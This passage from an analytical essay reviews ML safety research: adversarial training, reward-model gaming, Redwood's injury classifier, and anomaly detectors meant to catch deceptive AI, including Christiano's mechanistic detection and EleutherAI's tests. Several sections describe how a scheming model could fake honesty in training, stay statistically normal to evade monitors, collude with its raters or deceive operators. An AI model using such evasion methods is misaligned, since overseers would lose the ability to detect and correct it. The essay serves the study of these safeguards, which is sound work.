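Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only one of those is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance. A repeat of that fall would have been evidence of distraction, but the larger third study found a small and uncertain rise. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

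These results make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction cause a large drop in ordinary readers' concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the existential-risk side of the debate, draws the broader conclusion that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

But the critics worry mainly about resources. A funder cannot spend the same dollar on extinction and bias, even if readers can become more concerned about one without becoming less concerned about the other. Hoes and Gilardi asked people for their opinions soon after they had read the headlines, and didn't study how foundations divide their budgets, which subjects doctoral students choose or what legislators work on. Their headlines were also openly about catastrophe, whereas the complaint against the 2021 paper is that it hardly mentions the subject. Evidence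 about how ML safety affects resources would have to come from data on grants and careers.

### A test for empty claims

The dispute about motives could go on indefinitely, since both sides can cite the same sentence from the fifth post. It is more useful to ask whether the continuity argument has consequences. A claim has substance if believing it changes which projects people choose, if it excludes some projects, and if it could be false. "Our research benefits humanity" meets none of these conditions, because a laboratory could say it about any project.

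The continuity argument gives a person who fears extinction a reason to study anomaly detectors when she might otherwise have joined MIRI or gone into policy. If a researcher would have studied detectors anyway, the argument affects only how he introduces his paper. This is one reason existential-risk researchers find the argument substantial while many of their colleagues in ML consider it decorative.

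The two groups would choose differently on power-averseness, which means training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. Hendrycks and Woodside expect this to limit a model's options and reduce its economic value, and they ask what military would want such a feature. The case for it rests mostly on fear of what a misaligned system could do with power, so a company that cared only about making today's products reliable would have little reason to begin there.

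The 2021 table of ticks does poorly on exclusion. Work on every problem in it is marked as reducing future risks, so readers get no example of reliability work that doesn't. The 2022 post is more selective. Hendrycks and Woodside advise against teaching models people's preferences about particular tasks, such as which of two summaries they like better, partly because of the rule against capabilities externalities. They also argue that such preferences would be a poor guide in a radically changed world, and they prefer to model more durable values, such as wellbeing and impartiality. Someone interested only in better summaries would choose to teach the task preferences instead.

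The argument could also turn out to be false, at least for particular methods. Hendrycks and Woodside list criticisms under each problem, and several are specific enough for later evidence to confirm. Real hidden behaviour may differ so much from planted trojans that trojan detectors miss it. A detector may notice a rogue system only once nobody can stop it. If either turned out to be generally true, researchers would have a reason to drop that method from the list.

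Hendrycks and Woodside write that no single motivation has to be decisive and that the motivations together make a good case for each area. For anomaly detection they give eight hazards or uses and seven further arguments, so if experiments ruled out one, a defender could still cite the other fourteen. Accumulating reasons is a sensible way to support a broad portfolio, but it obscures what evidence would justify removing an area. They could have solved this by stating in advance which reason matters most.

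Claims about a particular method can therefore pass the test. The general claim that work on every problem in the program lowers future risk is much closer to rhetoric, because hardly any result would count against it.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

In February 2023 the continuity argument faced a practical test when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to fund the same research as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program, equal to a quarter of the planned total, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI.

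Parts of the call closely resemble the 2021 paper. NSF begins by observing that AI systems are growing fast, gaining new abilities and entering "high-stakes settings", which is nearly how the paper's abstract opens. Both texts include the criticism that developers test ML systems only on fixed sets of cases, and a request for ways to find unexpected behaviour inside a model. NSF's program description doesn't mention extinction or existential risk.

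Each applicant had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would be safe and propose a way to check that it was. Large projects, with budgets between $800,001 and $1.5 million, also had to include experiments on a real learning system. NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, though Hendrycks and Woodside had given adversarial robustness their top grade for importance less than a year before.

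The announcement to the AI safety community had a different emphasis. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on LessWrong, reported that the call followed "a year of negotiation" and credited Open Philanthropy with making it possible. The same announcement on the Alignment Forum quotes the passages on reading a model's internal logic and monitoring for anomalies, which were likely to interest people worried about hidden intentions. One reader calculated that the program was worth about as much as a year of global spending on AI safety, based on an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Another disputed the post's claim that the call excluded research with large capabilities externalities, and thought it would still allow work that improved a model's awareness of its situation.

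So the program also had two audiences, and critics could reasonably ask whether private donors had bought influence over public science. The rules gave donors little say in the awards, since NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. Its partners could observe the process and read anonymized reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Donors could still have influenced which subjects the call covered, and the year of negotiation suggests that someone tried to.

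In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for the first eleven projects. Its summaries of five of them mention robots, self-driving vehicles or other autonomous systems. These projects include a supervisor that steps in when a home robot or car is about to do something unsafe, and a framework that tests driving software on rare but realistic scenarios. A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems under unusual conditions. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison would work on detecting data unlike the training data, one of the program's central topics.

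Two of the eleven deal with generative AI or similar systems. Only one, a Harvard project, has "long term" in its title, and its researchers hoped to prove mathematically that AI systems would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences. NSF lists preventing bias and discrimination among the expected benefits of that work, so at least one project addressed a harm that critics accuse the field of neglecting.

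This list gives little support to the fear that the technical name diverts public money to a contested cause. Most of the projects are engineering research that someone indifferent to extinction could willingly fund. Open Philanthropy's money seems to have subsidised conventional safety work. An AI ethics critic could reply that NSF might otherwise have spent its share on studying discrimination or surveillance. That is possible, since the list of winners doesn't show what the agency would have funded instead.

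The same list gives less support to people who defend the program as a way to prevent extinction. NSF asked for methods that would work on state-of-the-art systems and for an argument that the results could have a lasting impact. It didn't ask applicants to show that their methods would still work on far more capable systems. Two reviewers who disagreed about the continuity argument could therefore have agreed on every proposal's score.

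The argument did matter to Open Philanthropy, which needed a reason to think that research on robots and power grids would reduce the risks of advanced AI. To judge whether that $5 million served this purpose, it would have to find out which of the resulting methods still work on much stronger models, and whether anyone uses them on those models.

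## Adversarial robustness and the gaming of learned objectives

Research on adversarial attacks is the part of the program that looks most like ordinary security engineering. Hendrycks and his co-authors connect it to existential risk by comparing attackers with AI systems that pursue flawed goals. An attacker searches for inputs that a classifier mislabels, and a capable system told to earn a high score will similarly find errors in the scoring. If the comparison holds, people who learn to defend classifiers are also learning to set goals that powerful systems can't exploit.

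### How adversarial training works

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each possible label. During training, a program measures how wrong the scores are with a number called the loss, then adjusts the classifier's internal settings, or weights, to lower the loss. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model fail. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

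Researchers who study such attacks have to limit them, since an attacker could otherwise fool a classifier by replacing the cat in a picture with a dog. They usually require the size of the change, δ, to be at most ε, as measured by an ℓp norm. When p is infinity, the size of δ is the largest change to any one pixel value. When p is 2, it is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, with each pixel value treated as a coordinate.

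Adversarial training turns these attacks into training material. Its best-known version comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, and theirs is the image-classifier paper for which Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sample risk sheet. The method looks for weights θ that solve this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E means the average over the training data. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage to the current classifier, and the trainer picks the weights for which even that damage is small. In practice the two take turns:

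1. The program takes a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture, it searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. It moves to the next batch and attacks the new weights.

The search in the second step adds a lot of computation to training. It is also approximate, so a stronger attack within the same limit may still fool a classifier that withstands the attacks used in training. The third step assumes that the original label is still correct. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered, so nobody has to relabel the altered pictures. Relabeling is hard to avoid when applying the method to other kinds of data.

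### Why an optimiser resembles an attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues recall an AI agent that earned a high score in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and ran into other boats. The score was only a proxy for what the designers wanted, and the agent found a way to score well without doing what they intended.

Many newer systems use a neural network as the proxy. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements until it can rate outputs without them, then train a second network to earn high ratings. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this training rewards the second network for exploiting any errors in the first, as adversarial examples do. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to future systems that optimise a learned proxy for human values. They compare such a system to a "white-box" adversary, one with full access to the model it attacks.

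Suppose V(a) is how good an action really is and e(a) is the reward model's error, so that the rating is R(a) = V(a) + e(a). An agent that searches for the highest R will find actions with high value, large errors or both, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. If V and e are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, an action with rating r has an expected true value of r/2. On average, half of any improvement in the rating is then real, so the search is inefficient but still useful. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. For example, a reward model might rate all but one plan in 10,000 correctly, but rate the faulty plan above every good one. The agent examines plans at random and carries out the highest-rated one. The table gives the chance that it carries out a faulty plan, for reward models with different numbers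 of nines of accuracy.

| Nines of reliability | 100 plans examined | 10,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

This is an extreme case of reward model over-optimisation, in which searching harder for a high rating eventually makes the real outcome worse. Each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) lets the agent search about ten times as many plans at the same risk. An agent that learned from earlier attempts would find the faults sooner than one searching at random. Another remedy is to restrict the search. Developers who train a language model against a reward model commonly do this by penalising the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

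Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an imperfect proxy can be good enough, because if gaming it becomes hard enough, the optimiser "can be impelled to optimize the objective correctly". They compare this to military information security, where defenders who can't stop every attack try to make attacks harder. The argument works as long as honest effort is the easier way to earn a high rating. But a more capable system will find both honest work and gaming easier, and the argument doesn't guarantee that honest work will remain the easier of the two.

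They also write that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". That follows only if the model has learned the right values. Suppose the people who supplied the training judgements preferred confident answers to correct ones. A reward model could copy their preference perfectly, resist every attack and still reward confident mistakes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a second reason for studying robustness that requires fewer assumptions. People will use automated monitors to watch AI systems for destructive behaviour, and a monitor is of little use if the system it watches can easily find destructive behaviour that the monitor misses. This reason applies even if nobody builds a learned model of human values.

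### From altered images to unforeseen attacks

Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that ℓp distances may be irrelevant to proxies, but they offer two replies. One is that advanced AI may include vision components, which should resist small changes to images. That is plausible, but such resistance protects a system from misperceiving its inputs and doesn't keep it from pursuing the wrong objective. Their main reply is that the general method could still be applied to proxies, "given a suitable distance metric".

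A suitable metric may be hard to find. Two written plans can differ by one word, such as the name of the account that receives a hospital's money, and have very different values. If small changes can alter the right answer, the trainer can't reuse the old label and must ask someone to judge each altered plan. If the system being trained is more capable than its judges, they may not be able to tell whether a plan is good. The ℓp limit let researchers avoid this problem by keeping the original labels, so they would face it if they gave up the limit.

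Even within present research, results on images don't carry over easily to text. Hendrycks and Woodside explain that researchers often work on images because attacks there are strongest. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can calculate which small adjustments will help, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. Hendrycks and Woodside expect attacks to become more powerful as models become more intelligent, and want practice against the most powerful ones available. But the criticisms of the area they list include that little knowledge transfers between image and text research, and that it is unclear how large a role continuous signals will play in strong AI outside perception.

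Unforeseen attacks are a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to study visible attacks and attacks that the defender doesn't know in advance. They observe that malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. Someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the image, which looks trivial to a person but may be a very large change in ℓp distance.

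*Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, warns against assuming that a model which does well on one reliability metric will do well on others. It also identifies several techniques that improved more than one metric. A particularly promising approach was to adapt a model already trained on broad data to the task, instead of training a new one from scratch. This suggests that some gains are general, but researchers have to test for them.

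An attacker that learns is even harder to stop. Adversarial training includes an attacker that adapts to the classifier, but the classifier usually stops changing once training ends. Hendrycks and colleagues note that existing defences are typically static and suggest that future ones could evolve during use. They also think defenders may be able to protect a private model by limiting how often outsiders can query it. That limit would be hard to apply to a reward model, since an agent in training needs a rating for every attempt.

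Hendrycks and Woodside list the objection that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other would collude, which would make all this work irrelevant. If the AI system that supplies the ratings colludes with the agent to game them, making that system more resistant to attack won't help. The objection as they state it is very strong, since it holds only if such systems would necessarily collude, whatever their goals.

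### Critch's low rating for robustness

Robustness research could succeed technically and still do little to prevent extinction. In 2020 Critch, who co-wrote the report on human existential safety that the 2021 paper later cited, scored ten research areas by how much they would help with risks comparable to human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave 1 out of 10 both to out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns systems whose surroundings differ from those in training, and to preference learning, the field that reward models belong to. His highest scores, 8 each, went to interpretability and to accountability in machine learning.

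Critch expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to put more AI into service sooner. He also thought that researchers in the area seldom reflected on society and human values, which left them collectively blind to the consequences of the technology they were helping to build. He doubted that the field would ever lack workers, because companies can't sell products that break when conditions change. He scored the field's neglect at 5 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and predicted 1 by 2030. His objections therefore concern the continuity argument's premises that nobody else would do the work in time and that the work reduces the danger more than it speeds it up.

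Critch thought the underlying problem mattered. He imagined society performing a risky operation a million times, such as handing a decision to an AI system. To be just 55% sure that none of the million leads to disaster, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. They may know that the operation was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, but not whether it will stay safe as the setting changes. This question of robustness was his main reason for giving the area 4 out of 10 for educational value.

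Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. A car maker will fix the failures that its customers run into every week. It has much less reason to pay for protection against something that has never happened, and existential risks are in that category.

Adversarial robustness was not one of Critch's ten areas, and his objections fit it less well. Most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training, so it can hardly have sped up deployment much. But Hendrycks and Mazeika mark the method on their form as trading off strongly against capabilities or economic value, and their guidance treats high sensitivity to competitive pressure as evidence that a method isn't viable unless firm regulations require it. A version with a small enough tradeoff for companies to adopt voluntarily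 would be more useful, but also more open to Critch's objection.

### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training without limiting attacks to small changes in the input. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a system that would never fail catastrophically in use, and they tested their approach on a harmless stand-in task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury.

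They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the examples they found. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. People labelled all the new examples because the attackers could write anything, so old labels couldn't be relied on.

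The team also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any continuation that the final classifiers scored above roughly 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked those that passed about as much as unfiltered ones. To measure reliability on ordinary cases, the team used 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless excerpts rejected |
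|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts only | 2 | 25.5% |
| With contractors' attacks added | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% |

The first classifier already missed only about 0.08% of injuries. Adversarial training didn't measurably improve on that, and a difference between two misses and three is too small to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold.

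Adversarial training made the classifiers harder for people to break. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, though the second figure has a wide 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Training on the earlier attacks also made the later, tool-assisted attack harder, so some resistance carried over between methods. One researcher scored ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier they came from, and found that the later classifiers' failures tended to describe less serious or less certain injuries.

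Doubling the attacker's work is a real improvement, but a small one by the standard of the proxy argument. If the time needed to find a failure is inversely proportional to the failure rate, doubling it adds about 0.3 of a nine of reliability. That might discourage a paid contractor, but it would hardly hinder an AI system that could make a million attempts.

Redwood's researchers later regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. They had hoped for a classifier with no failures they could find, but they still found some by sampling at random. After publication, one of them used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a passage in which a character plainly dies a violent death. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to be accepted.

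They suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of their contractors' attacks. This would explain why it took longer to fool with similar attacks but still failed on a blatant one. They also blamed their own decisions to tell contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led to examples with borderline injuries, and to update the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. They therefore didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work, and moved on to simpler tasks where a computer could check the answers.

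Their criticism of the task matters more for the continuity argument. When a classifier misses an injury, it has often just misinterpreted the sentence, and a bigger model would make fewer such mistakes even if nobody had learned how to control it. Redwood's experiment therefore mostly measured the competence of a small model. The catastrophes Redwood worried about, such as an AI hacking the data centre where it runs and feeding its operators false information, require skill. A system able to do this is competent enough to avoid it, so the question is whether training can make it reliably refrain.

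It also did not directly test the claim about proxies, because the attackers were people and not an AI system in training. A closer test would train agents against an ordinary reward model and against one hardened by adversarial training, and have independent judges rate the results. If hardening works as Hendrycks and Mazeika hope, agents should be able to train against the hardened model for longer before the real quality of their work falls. Repeating the test with stronger agents would show whether the advantage lasts.

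The 2022 texts mostly contain expectations about larger models. Redwood's classifier had 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to perform much better but leave them in "qualitatively the same situation". Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that general progress in AI barely helped adversarial robustness. They reported that no model was as robust as a person, even on a very simple dataset of handwritten digits.

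Comparing a small model with a large one on the same attacks can mislead when the attacks were built to fool the small one. A reader gave Redwood's violent passage to GPT-3, a much larger model than the classifier, and asked it to go through the text step by step. GPT-3 recognised the injury. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had built the passage to fool a different model. Testing whether scale had helped would mean attacking the larger model with the same tools and seeing how long it took to fail.

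## Anomaly detection and systems that hide their intentions

Redwood's classifier looked for one kind of harm, which its designers had specified in advance. An anomaly detector should also catch hazards that nobody anticipated. Anomaly detection is the running example in Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide, so it is the fullest case they make for the continuity argument. It is also a hard case for the argument, because a system that intends to deceive its operators has a strong reason to look normal.

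### How a detector scores an input

As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many detectors use these numbers to describe what is normal. A common method works like this:

1. Run the network on trusted examples and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Compute their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
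3. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
4. Flag the input if d is above a chosen threshold.

The covariance matters because values that are common individually can be rare in combination. Many men are 190 cm tall and many weigh 55 kg, but very few men of that height weigh so little. The Mahalanobis distance puts such a man far from the average, even though neither his height nor his weight alone would.

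Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the data are around the new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. This helps when normal data form several separate clusters. Outlier Exposure changes the training instead, and also trains the detector on a varied set of real outliers. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that this greatly improves detection of kinds of anomaly that were not in the set.

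A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. Researchers usually summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies a detector catches (its recall) against the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

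### From warning operators to watching for rogue AI

Today, an anomaly detector alerts a person or switches the system to a cautious fallback. For example, a delivery robot on a flooded street could stop and call its operator. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors to suggest where an anomaly came from and to separate nuisances from hazards. In 2021 the basic task was still unsolved. Detectors for large images could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise as anomalous.

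Hendrycks and Mazeika extend this use to future systems in stages. Each stage needs an assumption that they mostly leave unstated. The right-hand column of the table lists these assumptions.

| Stage | What the detector does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Warns of unfamiliar inputs and triggers a fallback | Hazardous inputs differ from the training data |
| Present to near future | Notices proxy gaming, misuse and unexpected abilities | These look different from normal operation |
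| Future | Notices that a model has acquired a new goal, such as preserving itself | The goal changes something the detector measures |
| Future | Notices deception | The system cannot make its deception look normal |
| Future | Acts as a watchdog against rogue AI, with "substantial lead time" | Signs appear well before the harm |

They say detection "can help" with proxy gaming, but only that it "could possibly help" with deception. Even the claim about gaming depends on the reference data. If an agent gamed its reward throughout training, the detector will have learned to treat gaming as normal, and it might rate an honest attempt at the task as more anomalous.

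The sample risk sheet for Outlier Exposure states that anomaly detection "may be essential" for finding misaligned or power-seeking AIs, because such systems would probably be actively concealed. Concealment is a good reason to want a detector, but it also removes the difference between normal and dangerous behaviour that anomaly detection currently relies on.

The same sheet concedes that supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples of the danger, sometimes works better for monitoring. But it argues that some dangers will always be too rare or too new to have labelled examples. This is a sound reason to keep both methods.

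### Ten dangerous episodes in a million

Suppose an AI system carries out a million episodes of work, ten of them dangerous. A detector flags 99% of dangerous episodes and 1% of safe ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.9995, close to a perfect 1.

The detector catches an average of 9.9 of the ten dangerous episodes in a million. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 1,000 is therefore real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

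Because so few alarms would be real, operators would soon start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect better detectors to reduce it, but for dangers this rare, the false alarm rate has to be far below 1%.

One practical remedy is to respond to alarms automatically. If the fallback disrupts little, such as repeating a step more slowly, the system can use it in 1% of episodes and nobody has to read the alarms. The other is to run a further check on the flagged episodes. A check with the same error rates would leave about 110 alarms, nearly ten of them real, but only if its mistakes were independent of the detector's.

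Now suppose the system deliberately behaves as usual during the dangerous episodes.

| Dangerous episodes | Recall | Caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unusual | 99% | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| Partly disguised | 50% | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Indistinguishable from safe ones | 1% | 0.1 | about 10,000 |

The total number of alarms barely changes, so operators could not tell from their workload that the detector had stopped working. To catch nine of ten indistinguishable episodes, they would have to lower the threshold until the detector flagged about 900,000 episodes.

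A defender of the program can reply that a system that must always look normal can do only what normal systems do, which rules out many ways of causing harm. This benefit is real, but it is smaller if the system can cause a disaster through a series of ordinary steps, or can behave normally until its first unusual act would be decisive.

### What happens after an alarm

In the fifth "Pragmatic AI Safety" post, Hendrycks and Woodside list the criticism that detection may come too late: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." Their case for detection offers an answer, since they hope to find rogue systems that are already causing harm on a smaller scale and to set tripwires that expose misaligned systems before they can do damage.

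The answer works if the first detectable sign appears, and somebody recognises it and acts, before the danger becomes unstoppable. Better detectors shorten only part of this process. A backlog of 10,000 alarms could use up months of lead time, so false alarms can also make detection come too late. A system that understands its situation may avoid small harms because they would reveal its intentions.

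Hendrycks and Woodside also list the complaint that detection protects people without preventing the hazard. A detector might reveal that a system is deceptive, but it won't make the system honest. They acknowledge that engineers of other high-risk technologies prefer prevention, but they think any serious safety effort must include ways to detect failures, since some will happen anyway. The human body and computer security centres both rely heavily on detection. This reply justifies detection as one layer among several and leaves the problem of deceptive goals to alignment research.

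Another objection is that more intelligent models will find anomalies easy to detect, so today's work is unnecessary. Hendrycks and Woodside doubt that even a superintelligence could spot every rare catastrophe as it began, or every malicious user with a new strategy. Detecting these threats earlier would therefore still be worthwhile.

They accept the criticism that researchers are "only slightly focused" on adversarial anomalies, which are designed to escape detection, and agree that anomaly detection for text is also neglected. This neglect gives new researchers a reason to work on both problems, since nobody else may do so in time. But it weakens the claim that the existing field already addresses deception, because most of its research is on anomalies that nobody designed to escape detection.

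### Looking for unusual reasons

In November 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way to redesign anomaly detection for models that deceive. He described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault, so it predicts a picture of a diamond. It would produce the same picture if it predicted that a robber would swap the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames. The model's internal reason for the prediction differs between the two cases, but someone who sees only the picture can't tell them apart.

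Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag that change. Let f(x) measure a property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Researchers look in the model's internal workings for an explanation of why f varies around its average E[f] on a trusted dataset. For a new input x*, they check how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for. Whether an input passes this test depends on how the model handles it, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

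Christiano's deceptive case is a video-prediction model with a hidden goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It predicts honestly during training because it expects to survive only if it does, but once in use it gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion. Although both behaviours serve the paperclip goal, Christiano argues that they count as having different reasons, because the test concerns what makes the outputs vary. In training they vary with the model's beliefs about the video, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy.

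That answer depends on how finely the explanation divides up reasons. If "pursuing its goal" counts as one reason, the detector treats the rebellion as normal. If every new line of thought counts as a new reason, the detector flags any unfamiliar problem and the false alarms return. Christiano had no adequate definition of "explanation" when he wrote, and he thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

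The method would not fully answer the objection about lateness either. After an alarm, operators could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot judge the flagged case.

### Tests on quirky language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran some of the most direct tests. Its researchers trained language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule was sometimes right, so checking whether an answer was correct could not reliably tell the two apart. The researchers built a detector from easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on hard ones. In December 2023 EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95.

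That result had a weakness, because a detector could succeed just by recognizing the character's name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, gave each character sixteen names and tested detectors on names that were not in their trusted data. This made most of the tasks harder. The team compared Mistral 7B with the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, both small by the standards of commercial models.

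The table gives average results for two detectors. The Mahalanobis detector scores each case as it arrives. The quantum entropy detector also uses the whole unlabelled batch of test cases, so it suits situations where operators can wait. The last column applies the bell-curve assumption to the example of ten dangerous episodes in a million. This column is only illustrative because it is based on averages, and results differ greatly between tasks.

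| Model and detector | Average AUROC | Caught out of 10, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 1.5 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 4.3 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.8 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.791 | 1.2 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic for both models, with some detectors reaching an AUROC of 1, but it failed on most other tasks for Llama. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than chance. Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently on three of the tasks, which explains part of its poor results. But it did learn the difference for city populations and for judging sentiment, and detectors still did poorly on both.

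In an update on the Llama tests, EleutherAI called the results "discouraging". Its researchers concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that their methods would not reliably detect, and they gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

The results also give little support to the mechanistic part of the idea. The team used attribution patching, which estimates how much changing particular internal activations would alter the final answer. In a summary on LessWrong, EleutherAI reported that none of the methods based on it consistently beat detectors that used the activations alone. Attribution patching is a rough substitute for the explanations Christiano wanted, so this is stronger evidence against the available tools than against his proposal.

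Using several detectors also didn't provide a good set of independent checks. The results of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed together. An attribution-based detector was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve performance.

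The distance between Alice's and Bob's cases in the model's activations best predicted whether a detector succeeded. No detector did well when the cases were close together. A deceptive system that kept its internal states close to their usual pattern would be hard to detect for the same reason.

The drop from Mistral to Llama is a warning for the continuity argument, because it suggests that a method may not carry over even between two small models. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study of unusual requests in which larger models made anomalies easier to detect.

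EleutherAI also tried its detectors on adversarial images. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 with a standard classifier but did no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist attacks. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

Bob wasn't trying to hide either. He followed a bad rule, and nothing in his training rewarded him for looking like Alice. Christiano had suggested a harder test, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker plants a trojan in the model, so the attacker can design the trojan to evade that method. He thought that if the defender won reliably, it would be meaningful evidence that people can tell a model's different mechanisms apart.

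## Calibration and honesty

An operator who can't spot a deceptive system from the outside could still supervise it if it faithfully reported the information it had. Such reporting doesn't require full truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (stating them with the right confidence) and honesty (asserting only what the model believes). They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy, because improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities.

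### One false answer, three possible causes

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant tells an operator that a relief valve is closed when it is open. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The system is inaccurate. A faulty sensor points to a closed valve, and the system reports 90% confidence. It is right in nine out of ten cases of this kind, and this is the tenth.
- The system is overconfident. The evidence is mixed and it is right in only six out of ten such cases, but it reports 99% confidence.
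- The system is lying. It has worked out that the valve is open, but an open valve would mean a shutdown and a lower production score.

A better sensor or a more capable model would help with the inaccurate system. The overconfident system needs its confidence corrected, which can be done without teaching it anything new about valves. More information wouldn't help with the lying system, because it already had the correct answer.

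Accuracy matters to the plant's owner, but Hendrycks and Mazeika leave it out because a system with better beliefs about the world is better at almost everything, including causing harm, and because many other people are already working on it. This is one place where present reliability differs from the program's idea of safety, since a customer who wants a reliable assistant probably wants correct answers first.

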